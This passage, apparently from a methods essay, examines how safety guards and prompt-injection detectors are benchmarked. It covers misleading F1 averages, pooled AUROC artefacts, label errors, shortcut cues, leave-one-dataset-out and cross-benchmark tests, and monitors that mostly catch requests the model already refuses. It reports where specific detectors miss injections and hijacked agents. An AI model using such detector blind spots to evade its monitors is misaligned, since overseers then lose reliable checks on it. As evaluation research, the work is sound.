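This makes low recall look better than it is. ShieldGemma's F1 of 57.3 on HarmBench means it caught 96 of 239 prompts, or 40%. Flagging prompts by coin flip would catch about half and get an F1 of around 67. NVIDIA's NemoGuard caught 60% and gets an F1 of 75.2.

"Always unsafe" scores 100 on both sets. Five of the guards' scores are also 100, and those columns don't distinguish them from the scores of a guard that blocks every prompt. *HaloGuard 1.0* names SimpleSafetyTests as the best benchmark for both of its models. A score of 100 there does show that a guard missed none of the hundred harmful prompts, but recall would show this more plainly.

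Leaving out these two of the seven datasets changes the ranking. Llama Guard 4 averages almost six points more than ShieldGemma over all seven, but over the other five it averages 67.2 and ShieldGemma averages 69.7.

Averaging FPR has a related problem, because a dataset without harmless prompts has no FPR. If a guard averages 7% over the five datasets that have one, software that counts the other two as zero would report an average of 5%.

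### Choosing and weighting the datasets

*GLiGuard* uses only five of the seven sets, omitting Aegis and ToxicChat. This raises Llama Guard 4's average from 75.9 to 82.5, although its scores on the remaining sets are the same. The trivial classifier's average rises even more, to 75.8, which is well above the 69.6 that *GLiGuard* reports for ShieldGemma. GLiGuard's own average of 87.7 is only 12 points above the trivial classifier's.

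(*GLiGuard* calls its scores "macro-averaged F1", and *HaloGuard 1.0* uses "macro-F1" in the same way. Both apparently mean harmful-class F1 averaged over datasets, not the average over the two classes.)

Liu and colleagues weight each dataset's F1 by its number of prompts. Their six prompt sets exclude Aegis 2.0. ToxicChat makes up 41% of the weighted average, and the two all-harmful sets together make up 5%, compared with a third under equal weights. Applying their weights to the scores in HaloGuard's table gives 69.6 for ShieldGemma and 65.1 for Llama Guard 4. Equal weights on the same six sets give 69.7 and 76.8. Weighting by prompts lowers the average for "always unsafe" from between 66 and 70 to about 45.

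Neither weighting datasets equally nor weighting them by size is correct. Equal weights make a dataset of 100 prompts count as much as one of 2,853, and weighting by size gives the most influence to whichever team collected the most data. An operator would want weights that reflect the application's traffic, and neither method is designed to provide them.

### The same detector on two test sets

Scores can also differ between datasets only because prevalence differs. Suppose set A has 100 harmful and 900 harmless prompts, set B has 800 harmful and 200 harmless prompts, and a detector has a TPR of 0.80 and an FPR of 0.10 on both.

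On set A, the detector makes 80 correct flags and raises 90 false alarms, for an F1 of 160/270, or 59.3. On set B, it makes 640 correct flags and raises 20 false alarms, for an F1 of 1,280/1,460, or 87.7. "Always unsafe" gets 18.2 on A and 88.9 on B, so the detector is far above the floor on A and slightly below it on B. Without these floor scores, a reader might think the detector worked much better on B.

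A classifier can get worse while its reported F1 rises. Suppose the developer releases a second version with the same TPR but a higher FPR of 0.30, and tests it only on set B. Its F1 is 85.3, compared with 59.3 for the first version on set A.

### Pooling datasets

Some evaluators pool their datasets and calculate one AUROC. AUROC doesn't depend on the share of harmful examples within a single dataset, but pooling datasets with different shares can still raise it.

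Suppose a scorer gives every prompt in set A a random number between 0 and 0.5, and every prompt in set B a random number between 0.5 and 1. Within each set its AUROC is 0.5, because it can't tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. In the pooled data, most harmful prompts come from B and most harmless ones from A, so most comparisons are between a harmful prompt from B and a harmless one from A. The scorer gets all of those right:

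- harmful from B, harmless from A: 72.7% of pairs, all ranked correctly
- harmful from A, harmless from B: 2.0% of pairs, all ranked wrongly
- both from the same set: 25.3% of pairs, half ranked correctly

The pooled AUROC is 0.727 + 0.126, or 0.85. If the two sets had the same harmful share, correct and incorrect pairs would be equally common and the scorer would get 0.50.

In general, the pooled value is a weighted average over all pairs of datasets:

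pooled AUROC = Σᵢⱼ (Pᵢ/P) · (Nⱼ/N) · Aᵢⱼ

Here Pᵢ is the number of harmful texts in dataset i, Nⱼ is the number of harmless texts in dataset j, and P and N are the totals. Aᵢⱼ is the chance that a harmful text from i scores higher than a harmless one from j. Only the terms with i = j measure detection within a dataset, and in this case they have a quarter of the weight.

Pooling can also make a good detector look bad. If a detector ranks every prompt correctly within each set but scores every prompt in A higher than every prompt in B, its pooled AUROC is only 0.27. The problem is calibration between sources, which is a real defect if an operator will use one threshold for both kinds of prompt.

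A classifier can also score above chance on pooled public test sets by using only which dataset each prompt came from. Scoring each prompt by the harmful share of its dataset gives a pooled AUROC of 0.74 across the six test sets in HaloGuard's table whose harmful counts are known. A trained detector can pick up the same information from a dataset's style.

### Disagreements over what counts as harmful

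A guard's score also depends on how closely its developer's definition of harm matches that of the people who labelled the dataset. Markov and colleagues compared OpenAI's moderation model with Perspective API. OpenAI's model scored higher on test data labelled under its own categories, with an AUPRC for hate of 0.80 against Perspective's 0.69. On the Jigsaw collection of toxic comments, Perspective scored higher in four of the five categories where both had scores, including threats (0.75 against 0.61), even though OpenAI had trained its model on some Jigsaw data. The team called this unsurprising and marked the comparisons where the categories matched only approximately. Few later guard papers mark such comparisons.

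Definitions change even within one series of datasets. *AEGIS* (Ghosh, Varshney and Galinkin, 2024) uses 13 critical and nine sparser categories of risk. Its successor, *Aegis2.0* (Ghosh, Varshney and Sreedhar, 2025), has 12 main categories and nine subcategories.

The Qwen team describes a deeper disagreement between datasets about borderline prompts. Some datasets label them safe and rely on the chatbot to answer responsibly, while others label them unsafe to stop them early. WildGuard scores 89.4 on Aegis and 72.1 on OpenAI Moderation. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* attributes the difference to policy, since WildGuard fits Aegis's labels well but is too restrictive for OpenAI's. Part of the difference would remain even if the datasets used the same policy, because the floor is probably at least 20 points higher on Aegis.

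A developer may also leave out a dataset because they disagree with what it counts as harmful. *HaloGuard 1.0* doesn't report results on RTP-LX, a multilingual set of toxic prompts. It argues that its guard is right to pass an insult aimed at a chatbot, because the insult isn't a request for harmful help. That is a reasonable description of the guard's job, but without RTP-LX, HaloGuard's average can't be compared with one that includes it.

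### Taking the better reading on each dataset

Qwen3Guard's middle label, "controversial", which counts as unsafe in strict mode and safe in loose mode, was meant to deal with these disagreements. For its averages, the Qwen team used whichever mode scored better on each dataset:

| Qwen3Guard 8B | Strict | Loose | Better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | 68.8 | 81.3 | 81.3 |
| Aegis | 91.4 | 76.0 | 91.4 |
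| Aegis 2.0 | 86.1 | 82.5 | 86.1 |
| ToxicChat | 68.9 | 82.8 | 82.8 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 99.5 | 97.4 | 99.5 |
| HarmBench | 100 | 98.5 | 100 |
| WildGuardTest | 88.9 | 85.6 | 88.9 |
| Average | 86.2 | 86.3 | 90.0 |

Neither mode alone averages more than 86.3. Choosing the mode after seeing the scores adds 3.7 points, which is more than the difference between many of the guards in the table.

HaloGuard's table uses only Qwen3Guard's strict scores, so its 0.8B model leads the largest Qwen3Guard by 4.7 points. The lead would be 0.9 points against Qwen's published average. Even when a single mode is used throughout, Qwen3Guard's average depends on which one is chosen. When weighted by prompts, as in *REALGUARD*, it is 76.5 in strict mode and 83.7 in loose mode.

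One argument for Qwen's approach is that an operator normally knows whether its policy is strict or permissive, and can set the mode to match. Mozilla.ai's documentation page *qwen3 guard* describes such a switch, which decides whether "controversial" texts pass. But an operator sets it before seeing the traffic, and without correct labels to guide the choice. It would be fair to choose the mode using validation data or the dataset's written policy, as long as every other guard in the comparison gets the same choice.

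*The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token* (Manohararajah and Thangarasa, 2026) introduces guards that use Qwen's three labels, and it also reports the better mode for each dataset. It runs all the guards on the same held-out items, which avoids the problem of mismatched subsets. However, Llama Guard 4 answers only "safe" or "unsafe", so it has one score per dataset, while the guards with three labels have the better of two.

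A trivial guard that calls every prompt "controversial" shows how lenient it can be to report the better mode for each dataset. Strict mode counts "controversial" as harmful, so the guard gets the F1 floor on a mixed dataset and 100 on an all-harmful one. Loose mode counts it as harmless, so the guard gets an FPR of zero on an all-harmless dataset.

Tuning an ordinary threshold separately for each dataset has the same effect, with more than two settings to choose from. Even a detector with random scores would then average at least as high as the "always unsafe" row. *GLiGuard* avoids this by using a threshold of 0.5 for every benchmark. It chose its rule for combining the model's outputs because that rule gave the best average F1, but using one rule for all datasets leaves much less room for a lucky fit.

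### Label errors

Some labels will be wrong even when everyone agrees on a definition. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* reports that 34 of the 219 Aegis 2.0 test rows that repeat a training prompt (16%) have the opposite label from the training copy. Three people labelled each item in WildGuardTest, and their agreement on whether prompts were harmful was moderate (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.55, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Majority voting removes some of the noise. *Disentangled Safety Adapters Enable Efficient Guardrails and Flexible Inference-Time Alignment* (2025) also uses a majority vote for Aegis 2.0 prompts with several labels, and counts ties as unsafe, which raises both the harmful share and the floor.

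The same rate of label errors can lower F1 far more on one dataset than on another. Suppose annotators wrongly labelled 5% of the harmless prompts in each of sets A and B as harmful. A perfect guard would flag only the truly harmful prompts. It would therefore seem to miss 45 of the 145 prompts labelled harmful in A, for an F1 of 81.6, but only 10 of the 810 in B, for an F1 of 99.4.

The HaloGuard team reviewed 1,420 of its guard's failures on English benchmarks against its own written safety policy. It judged that the benchmark label was wrong in 731 cases (51.5%) and the guard was wrong in 648 (45.6%), and left 41 undecided. It judged the label wrong for 77% of the missed prompts but only 3% of the false alarms. Under the team's corrected labels, the 0.8B model's F1 rose from 90.9 to 95.3 and its miss rate fell from 9.5% to 3.1%.

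The examples make the claim of frequent labelling errors plausible. One benchmark labels a request for a plan for world domination as harmful. Other examples are closer to differences of policy, such as "Tell me a joke about men", which a developer with a rule against social stereotypes might want to flag. The developer judged disagreements between its guard and the benchmark by the policy it had trained the guard to follow, which gave the guard an advantage. The team accepted 97% of the false alarms as real errors, which counts in its favour, since a purely self-serving review would have excused more.

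The corrected scores in *HaloGuard 1.0* may not be the conservative lower bound that the paper calls them. The team hadn't reviewed every failure, so further corrections could raise the scores, but it hadn't reviewed any successes either. If the guard and the benchmark both called a harmless joke harmful, the error still counts as a success, and correcting it would lower the score. The corrected F1 of 95.3 also can't be compared with the other guards' scores, because nobody reviewed those guards' failures.

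The corrected FPR is hard to explain. It falls from 4.3% to 3.2%, which the report attributes mainly to prompts moving from the harmful to the harmless class and enlarging the denominator. If the rate was calculated from pooled counts, the harmless class would have to grow by more than a quarter. It could gain at most the guard's misses, which are 9.5% of the harmful prompts, so there would have to be nearly three harmful prompts for every harmless one. But the seven test sets together contain more harmless prompts than harmful ones. Averaging the rates over datasets might explain the discrepancy, but a reader can't check that without the counts.

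### What can be compared

Recall and FPR for each dataset are the best starting point. They would have shown that the detector in the invented example performed equally well on sets A and B, and that its second version was worse. They also show differences in false positives that an average F1 can hide. In Manohararajah and Thangarasa's tests, Qwen3Guard 4B had an average F1 of 89.9 on English prompts, and their own 4B guard had 88.9. On a thousand difficult harmless prompts from the OR-Bench benchmark, Qwen3Guard flagged 82.2% and their guard flagged 7.2%. These results come from the developer of one of the two guards, but the difference is far too large to be due to rounding or luck.

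Average false positive rates (FPRs) and miss rates also need care, because a paper may report different averages for the same model. *HaloGuard 1.0* gives its 4B model an FPR of 4.7% and a miss rate of 7.7% in one table, and 3.5% and 9.6% in another. Its 0.8B model has 4.3% and 9.5% in both. The first table implies that the 4B model misses less harm than the 0.8B model, and the second implies that it raises fewer false alarms. That paper draws both conclusions, in different places.

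When a paper gives only F1, a reader can at least measure the gain over each dataset's floor. Dividing by the largest possible gain puts "always unsafe" at 0 and a perfect guard at 1:

relative gain = (F1 − floor) / (100 − floor)

| Guard | OpenAI Moderation | Aegis 2.0 | ToxicChat | WildGuardTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| ShieldGemma, 27B | 0.63 | 0.05 | 0.65 | −0.19 |
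| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| HaloGuard 1.0, 0.8B | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.89 |

*HaloGuard 1.0* describes ToxicChat as the hardest benchmark for its models and singles out Llama Guard 4's score of 51.3 there as weak. However, HaloGuard's margin over a classifier that flags everything is larger on ToxicChat than on Aegis 2.0 or OpenAI Moderation. By the same measure, Llama Guard 4 does worst on Aegis 2.0, where its score of 70.6 is higher than on ToxicChat but less than a point above flagging everything.

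The relative gain helps spot scores like that one, but it depends on prevalence. A detector with a TPR of 0.80 and an FPR of 0.10 on all four sets would have gains between 0.49 and 0.60, and on invented set B its gain would be negative. Within one dataset, the gain ranks guards in the same order as F1. It is undefined on single-class sets because the floor is already 100.

If the evaluator has TPR and FPR, it is better to recalculate F1 for every dataset at the same prevalence. At 10% prevalence, the first version of the invented detector has an F1 of 59.3 and the second has 35.6, regardless of which dataset the rates came from. For guards that output scores, calibrating AP to a common reference prevalence makes the same adjustment across all thresholds.

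None of these corrections makes the datasets equally hard. WildGuardTest includes harmless prompts written to look harmful, while ToxicChat contains whatever people typed into a public demo, so a 5% FPR on one isn't equivalent to a 5% FPR on the other. Labelling errors and differences in policy and training data also remain. HaloGuard's developers modelled their own prompts on the published training data of WildGuard, ToxicChat and both Aegis sets, and the guard's largest leads are on ToxicChat and WildGuardTest. It has no such lead on either Aegis set, so familiarity with the data can't fully explain those results.

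## Testing against simple baselines and unseen datasets

A detector that only recognises which source a text came from can beat every constant and random classifier. If every attack comes from one collection and every harmless text from another, its recall is 1, its FPR is 0, and no metric described so far would reveal the problem.

Real benchmarks come close to this. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) combined 105,034 prompts from 18 datasets of jailbreaks, prompt injections, harmful requests and harmless text. After Fomin merged two closely related datasets, six of the remaining 17 contained only malicious prompts, five only harmless ones and six both. We can calculate from the class counts how well a classifier would do using only the source. The previous section's source-only scorer, which scores each prompt by the share of its dataset that is malicious, would get a pooled AUROC of about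 0.97. Flagging every prompt from a dataset that is at least half malicious would label 90% of prompts correctly.

A detector could learn to tell which dataset a prompt came from. Fomin trained a logistic regression to identify a prompt's dataset from the internal activations of Llama 3.1 8B, and it was right for 89.1% of prompts. Accuracy rose to 96.6% with features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into parts that are easier to interpret. These results show that the shortcut was available to any detector trained on the same data, but they don't show that a detector used it.

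### Content-blind baselines

An evaluator can look for such shortcuts by training a crude detector only on incidental features, such as length or position, and reporting its score beside the real detector's.

Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, did this for probes, which are simple classifiers that read a language model's internal activations. They used AgentDojo, where an agent works through a task in several steps. In the usual evaluation, a step is positive if the agent has just read injected text, and the negatives are the other steps of the same attacked runs. Positives therefore differ from negatives in when they occur and how much text the agent has just read, as well as in whether that text contains an injection.

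The baseline uses seven numbers. Four describe the position in the conversation: the step number, the number of messages so far, the number of tool outputs so far, and whether the latest message is a tool output. The other three are the lengths of the prompt, the newest tool output, and all tool outputs combined. A logistic regression on these numbers reached an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98 in applications seen during training and 0.91 to 0.96 in new ones. Probes that read the model's activations reached 0.97 to 1.00, but the baseline's scores were already so high that they left little room for improvement.

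Kale and Vishwanath then replaced the negatives with "clean twins", each taken from the same step in a run of the same task without an injection. In most pairs, the two prompts are identical except for the injected text. Against clean twins, the seven numbers scored only 0.65 to 0.75. They stayed above 0.5 because an injection usually makes a tool output longer. The standard probes fell less, to a median of 0.87 in seen applications, so they were detecting something about the injection itself. But at the default threshold they flagged a median of 80% of the clean twins. At that false positive rate, even a probe that caught every attack would have an LR+ of only 1.25.

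Changing the classifier alone cut the share of clean twins flagged to 59%. Also adding clean twins and harmless text in the attack's formatting to the training data cut it to 17%. The old and new probes both scored near 1.00 on the usual evaluation, so it couldn't have shown this improvement.

The shortcut matters less at a strict threshold. In new applications, Kale and Vishwanath also set each probe's threshold so that it flagged 1% of the application's own normal tool outputs. The standard probe then caught a median of 87% of the attacks that had fooled the agent, and the retrained probe caught 74%. Most clean twins scored below that threshold, so the standard probe's weakness had little effect.

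### Reading a strong baseline and a weak one

A strong simple baseline shows that the test is easy to pass. Whether the detector relies on the same cue is a separate question.

In *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) compared probes on a web-browsing agent with a logistic regression on four numbers: the step, the length of the task, the length of the prompt, and how much longer the prompt was than its clean version. For injections in a page's text or in tool outputs, the baseline's AUROC was 1.000, while the probes scored 0.771 or lower. The baseline's perfect score comes from the last number, which is zero for every clean step and positive for every attacked one. The team could compute that number only because they had both versions of each step. The probes never saw the clean version, so they could not have used this cue, and neither could a detector in a real product.

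Other injections appeared as visible banners in screenshots, and on these the probe had an AUROC of 0.998. The team also put gibberish of the same length in the same banner and tested whether the probe scored the attack higher than the gibberish. The confidence interval for that AUROC included 0.5, but with only 20 test runs it was wide enough to allow a moderate difference. Li and colleagues conclude that the probe distinguishes clean steps from this kind of attack on this data. They say the results don't establish whether it detects malicious content or is unaffected by content.

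A baseline can be even simpler than a regression. Abbasi and colleagues used a rule that searches AgentDojo's records for five fixed attack strings. It has a recall of 0.996 and an FPR of 0 on ordinary records, so its AUROC is (0.996 + 1)/2, or 0.998. An AUROC of 0.99 on these records is therefore not evidence that a detector can do anything a text search can't.

A low baseline score does not prove that a test is sound, because the baseline covers only the cues that someone thought to include. AgentDrift ran a logistic regression on surface features to check that they could not solve its benchmark. Abbasi and colleagues later reached an AUROC of 0.999 on the same benchmark using word frequencies, and traced the result to the templates that generated the records. The token "2026", for instance, appears in 74% of ordinary training records and 5% of attacked ones. Masking names, dates or digits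 changed the AUROC by at most 0.001, since many other words carried the same information.

### Leaving out one dataset at a time

An evaluator who doesn't know which cues to look for can test on data from a new source, where at least the source-specific cues should stop working. In leave-one-dataset-out testing, the evaluator trains the detector on all datasets but one, tests it on the remaining one, and repeats this for every dataset. Ordinary cross-validation instead splits the examples at random, so every dataset contributes to both training and testing.

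Fomin evaluated probes on Llama 3.1 8B with cross-validation and with datasets left out. The pooled AUROC fell from 0.996 in cross-validation to 0.912 with datasets left out, below the 0.97 of a scorer given only each prompt's source. The drop was similar for Gemma 3 27B (from 0.999 to 0.920) and twice as large for Qwen 3.5 2B (from 0.998 to 0.829).

Six datasets came with an official test split, so Fomin could also compare the probe's accuracy on new prompts from a dataset used in training with its accuracy on a dataset left out of training. The last column below shows the accuracy of the better of the two constant classifiers.

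| Dataset | Malicious share | Familiar dataset | Dataset left out | Best constant classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| jayavibhav | 50% | 94.5% | 69.1% | 50% |
| Qualifire | 40% | 95.8% | 77.8% | 60% |
| deepset | 37% | 80.2% | 77.7% | 63% |
| SafeGuard | 30% | 97.9% | 96.7% | 70% |
| Mosscap | 100% | 99.5% | 79.4% | 100% |
| Enron emails | 0% | 99.2% | 82.6% | 100% |

The two accuracy columns use different samples of each dataset, so small differences mean little. But accuracy clearly barely changed on SafeGuard and fell 25 points on jayavibhav, about half of the probe's margin over a constant classifier. HarmBench had no test split. When Fomin left HarmBench out of training, the probe caught only 43% of its harmful requests.

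The per-dataset figures are easier to interpret than the pooled AUROC. A different probe scores each left-out dataset, and the probes may not use the same scale. As the previous section showed, pooling scores on different scales can lower AUROC even if the ranking within each dataset is unchanged. This may explain part of the fall from 0.996 to 0.912. AUROC can't be calculated for 11 of the 17 datasets individually, because each contains only one class.

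A detector can score lower on a left-out dataset without having used shortcuts, because the dataset might contain a kind of attack that the others lack or follow a different definition of harm. Fomin examined the 50 features with the largest weights in a classifier built on the sparse autoencoder and found 14 whose usefulness depended on a particular dataset being in the training data. Removing all 14 changed the pooled AUROC by only 0.1 points because other features made up for them, so Fomin does not claim that shortcuts cause the drop in score. Seven standard methods for making classifiers less dependent on their training sources also failed to eliminate the drop.

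The method can also be too lenient when two datasets come from the same team or generator, because leaving one out still leaves the other in the training data. 0DIN, a company that collects jailbreaks through a bug bounty programme, retrained its classifier without the 3,426 attacks from that programme. The classifier's AUROC fell from 0.954 to 0.733 on JailbreakBench but only from 0.878 to 0.800 on WildGuardTest. 0DIN attributes the smaller drop to WildGuardTest's similarity to WildJailbreak, which stayed in the training data.

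### Training on one benchmark and testing on another

Abbasi and colleagues tested a larger difference between training and test data in their study of hijacked agents. They trained five detectors on AgentDrift's synthetic records and tested them on AgentDojo's recorded runs, 2,294 of them hijacked and 392 ordinary. As a control, they also trained the same designs on AgentDojo and tested them on user tasks left out of the training data.

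| Detector | AUROC, trained on AgentDrift | AUROC, trained on AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|
| Ten features | 0.482 | 0.741 |
| Ten features and tool counts | 0.473 | 0.797 |
| Recurrent network | 0.513 | 0.840 |
| Step embeddings | 0.481 | 0.956 |
| Word frequencies | 0.520 | 0.996 |

After training on AgentDrift, none of the detectors did better than chance on the new benchmark. At the thresholds set in training, the detector with tool counts flagged 22.5% of hijacked records and 22.4% of ordinary ones, for an LR+ of 1.0, so it was effectively a random classifier. The word-frequency detector, nearly perfect on AgentDrift, flagged nothing, as an "always safe" classifier would.

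A detector trained on AgentDrift may score an AUROC near 0.5 on AgentDojo because it learned a rule that holds only on AgentDrift, or because its features carry too little information about hijacking in AgentDojo for any training to help. The control, training within AgentDojo, helps distinguish these explanations. The recurrent network, the step embeddings and the word frequencies all worked well there, so for them the problem was the transfer. The ten features reached only 0.741, so Abbasi and colleagues count them as weak on AgentDojo whatever the training data. With tool counts added, the result missed their preset threshold by 0.003, and they call that case mixed.

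A good result in the control shows only that the features can separate the classes in this benchmark, not that the detector has learned to recognise hijacking. The word-frequency detector scored 0.996, no better than the five-string rule's 0.998, and Abbasi and colleagues found that it largely detects whether an injection is present.

Meta's AlignmentCheck prompt, which needed no training on either benchmark, scored 0.930 on AgentDojo with Llama 3.3 and 0.934 with Claude Sonnet 5.5. Its input includes the agent's actions but not the injected text, so the labels must reflect something visible in those actions. This makes it unlikely that the trained detectors failed because the task was impossible. The scores may be slightly inflated, since Meta evaluated the prompt on AgentDojo.

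The benchmarks differ in several ways at once, so the study can't show which difference matters most. Unfamiliar tools may explain some of the poor transfer, because only 7 of AgentDojo's 67 tools occur in AgentDrift. When the team hid every tool name in AgentDrift's own test records, the recurrent network's AUROC fell from 0.936 to 0.674. But unfamiliar tools can't explain all of it, because the ten-feature detector ignores tool names and transferred no better than the rest. Its most heavily weighted feature was the average length of tool outputs, which were shorter in AgentDrift's attacked records and slightly longer in AgentDojo's.

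The choice of what to hold out also affects results within a single benchmark. In AgentDrift, testing on unseen tasks had no clear effect on any detector's AUROC, because all tasks in a domain use the same tools. Holding out a whole domain and its tools lowered the recurrent network's AUROC to between 0.64 and 0.74. If a paper reports only that it used "held-out data", readers can't tell which kind of test was run.

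### Fifteen released detectors on three benchmarks

Fomin and Abbasi's team trained their own detectors, but people who download a detector can't control its training data and often don't know what it was. *Passing the Test You Trained On*, the October 2026 comparison, tested fifteen released prompt-injection detectors on AgentDojo, on BIPIA (injections in emails, tables and code answers) and on τ-bench (simulated customer service). The paper's agent data came from replaying the correct tool calls for each task without a language model, so the outputs without an injection were certain to be harmless.

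The table gives recall at a 1% FPR for six of the detectors and two general models. The general models received the user's request and judged whether each tool output contained an attempt to change that request.

| Detector | BIPIA | AgentDojo | τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 95.1% | 2.1% | 52.7% |
| Sheltron | 57.2% | 20.1% | 95.2% |
| Horizon-Labs | 37.7% | 82.2% | 100% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 10.4% | 69.4% | 57.9% |
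| Prismor | 4.0% | 72.2% | 15.2% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 0.7% | 0.5% | 10.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B as judge | 14.9% | 57.4% | 54.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B as judge | 8.3% | 55.3% | 78.3% |
| Random scorer | 1% | 1% | 1% |

PIGuard was the best of the fifteen detectors on BIPIA but barely better than a random scorer on AgentDojo. It gave the same scores as Li and Liu's InjecGuard on every input in the study. Across the fifteen, the rank correlation between BIPIA and AgentDojo was 0.01. Between the two agent benchmarks it was 0.28, which could be due to chance with so few detectors.

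False alarm rates carried over better between sets of tool outputs. The detectors ranked similarly by FPR on harmless outputs from AgentDojo and τ-bench, with a rank correlation of 0.67, but this ranking was only weakly related to their false alarms on ordinary prose. ProtectAI v2 flagged 0.5% of web pages but 30% of AgentDojo's harmless tool outputs, and a deployment that stopped at every flag would have interrupted 69% of the tasks.

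The study searched the training data published by PIGuard's developers for benchmark text and found 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs, including 65 of the 75 text attacks in BIPIA's training half. None of the attacks in the test half appear, so PIGuard had not memorised the answers. But the test inputs come from the same generator and have the same form as the training inputs, so the 95.1% is a result on familiar data.

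PIGuard's training data also contained 53 of the 62 attack instructions that the study planted in τ-bench, though only as short prompts. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the outputs with an instruction from its training data and 55.8% of the others. The study concludes that a detector works on inputs whose form resembles its training inputs, and that having trained on the attack text matters much less. That fits Horizon-Labs, whose developers trained it on agent-style inputs and whose audited sources contain no text from any of the three benchmarks. Sheltron fits less well, because its developers also used agent-style inputs but it caught only 20% of AgentDojo's injections. The explanation is plausible but rests on few cases, since only two of the fifteen detectors had training data open enough to audit.

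### Simply asking a general model

A detector may pass every test so far and still be no better than a tool the operator already has, such as a general-purpose model asked whether a text is harmful.

*The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, 2025) introduced the BELLS benchmark and compared five specialised products with six general models given a one-line classification prompt. The BELLS score gives a quarter of the weight to recall on direct harmful requests, a quarter to recall on jailbreaks, and half to specificity. A classifier that flags everything or nothing therefore scores 0.5, as does one that flags at random, on average, whatever its flagging rate. GPT-4 came first with 0.926, and the best specialised product, NVIDIA's NeMo, scored 0.820. All six general models ranked above all five products, although the lead of the lowest-ranked ones over NeMo was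 well within the margin of error. GPT-4 may also have had an advantage, because the team used it for the first round of labelling.

The specialised products did badly partly because some were built for a narrower task. LLM Guard caught about 80% of jailbreaks and 0.2% of direct harmful requests, with no false alarms, for a score of 0.700. (The results table seems to have the headings of its two recall columns swapped, because the rates by harm category match the opposite columns. This doesn't affect the score.) A product built to detect jailbreaks may reasonably not flag a direct harmful request, but an operator who expected it to catch all misuse would find that it labels almost every direct request "safe".

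A year later, the gap had closed for some tasks. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) tested 33 systems, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. On ordinary content moderation, the best specialised guards and the best general models both caught 93% to 96% of harmful texts, and the typical guard was about five times as fast. General models had the higher median recall on three of four jailbreak datasets, while two dedicated detectors led on prompt injection. The two benchmarks tested different products, so comparing them does not cleanly measure progress, but the 2025 result no longer describes the best guards.

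The baseline also depends heavily on which model answers the question. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) gave general models and guards the same items from seven benchmarks. About half of the items were harmful. The likelihood ratios below are calculated from the published error rates.

| General model | Harmless items flagged | Harmful items missed | LR+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84.8% | 7.7% | 1.1 |
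| Mistral-7B | 40.3% | 10.2% | 2.2 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 27.2% | 7.5% | 3.4 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 9.8% | 54.1% | 4.7 |
| gpt-5.4-mini | 9.7% | 19.4% | 8.3 |
| gpt-4.1-mini | 5.7% | 24.9% | 13 |

Llama-3.1-8B behaves almost like a classifier that always answers "unsafe" here, as it did on R-Judge. Its macro-F1 of 0.44 is below the 0.50 of a fair coin, so beating it is very weak evidence that a guard works. Hu reports that all four dedicated guards in the study raised fewer false alarms than the general models' average of 32.9%, but Llama-3.1-8B inflates that average, and the other five main models average about 22%.

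An LLM judge's results also depend on the wording of its prompt. Fomin had Llama 3.1 8B judge the same texts with four different prompts. Recall on indirect injections ranged from 11%, with an FPR of 1.4%, to 93%, with an FPR of 18.9%. Hu found that swapping the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag" turned some models from flagging too much to flagging too little, or the reverse. A paper that compares its guard with "an LLM judge" should therefore name the model, print the prompt and give both error rates.

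### What the protected model already refuses

A guard for user requests usually protects a chatbot that can refuse on its own. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, took 647 harmful requests from three public benchmarks and sampled eight replies to each from Gemma 4 31B. The model complied at least once with 60 of the requests and refused or deflected the other 587 every time. A guard that flagged exactly those 587 would have a recall of 91% but would have stopped no harmful answers.

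Karne then measured recall separately on the requests the model answered and the requests it refused. The study used three versions of each request and seven monitors, with thresholds set to flag 1% of harmless prompts from real users. In every version, every monitor caught a larger share of the refused requests than of the answered ones, by a factor of 1.1 to 6.4. The table shows results for the four text guards on the version the model answered most often (340 of the 647 requests).

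| Guard | AUROC | Recall, refused requests | Recall, answered requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.70 | 26% | 4% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 0.85 | 55% | 26% |
| WildGuard | 0.96 | 63% | 47% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 0.86 | 63% | 55% |

Llama Guard 3 flagged about 95 of these requests, but the model would have answered only about 14 of them. WildGuard has a much better AUROC than gpt-oss-safeguard but caught fewer of the answered requests at this threshold.

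The model might have answered some requests because they were mild, and a guard would be right to let those through. Karne checked this on 344 requests that the model refused in one version and answered in another. For 86% of these requests, two automated graders both rated at least one answer harmful, so mildness explains little of the difference.

A flag on a refused request can still be useful, because an operator may want to find accounts that keep asking, and a model that refused eight times might comply on the ninth. The split between refused and answered requests is also specific to one model, although Karne found the same pattern with Qwen3 32B. If the chatbot changes, an evaluator would have to sample the replies again, since the new model may answer requests that the old one refused.

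Models also sometimes answer requests that they classify as harmful when asked. Mariaccia and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered up to 30% of the requests it correctly identified as harmful, and Mistral Large answered more than half. For those models, a second call used only to classify the request as harmful or not could block requests that the model would otherwise answer, so a new guard should have to outperform that second call as well as the model's refusals.

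## Setting out results so that a reader can check them

A detector may beat every baseline by chance, especially on a small test set. Authors can check for this with two short calculations. Readers can repeat these, and most of the other checks, if the paper includes enough of the underlying counts.

### Shuffling the labels

A permutation test measures how often a detector that ignores harm would score at least as well as the real one. The ten prompts used earlier to draw the curves, three of them harmful, are few enough to do it by hand:

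1. Keep the detector's ranking and compute the metric with the true labels. The AUROC is 17/21, or 0.81.
2. Hand out the same labels, three harmful and seven harmless, in a different order, and compute the AUROC again.
3. Repeat this for every possible order. Three labels can go to ten prompts in 120 ways.
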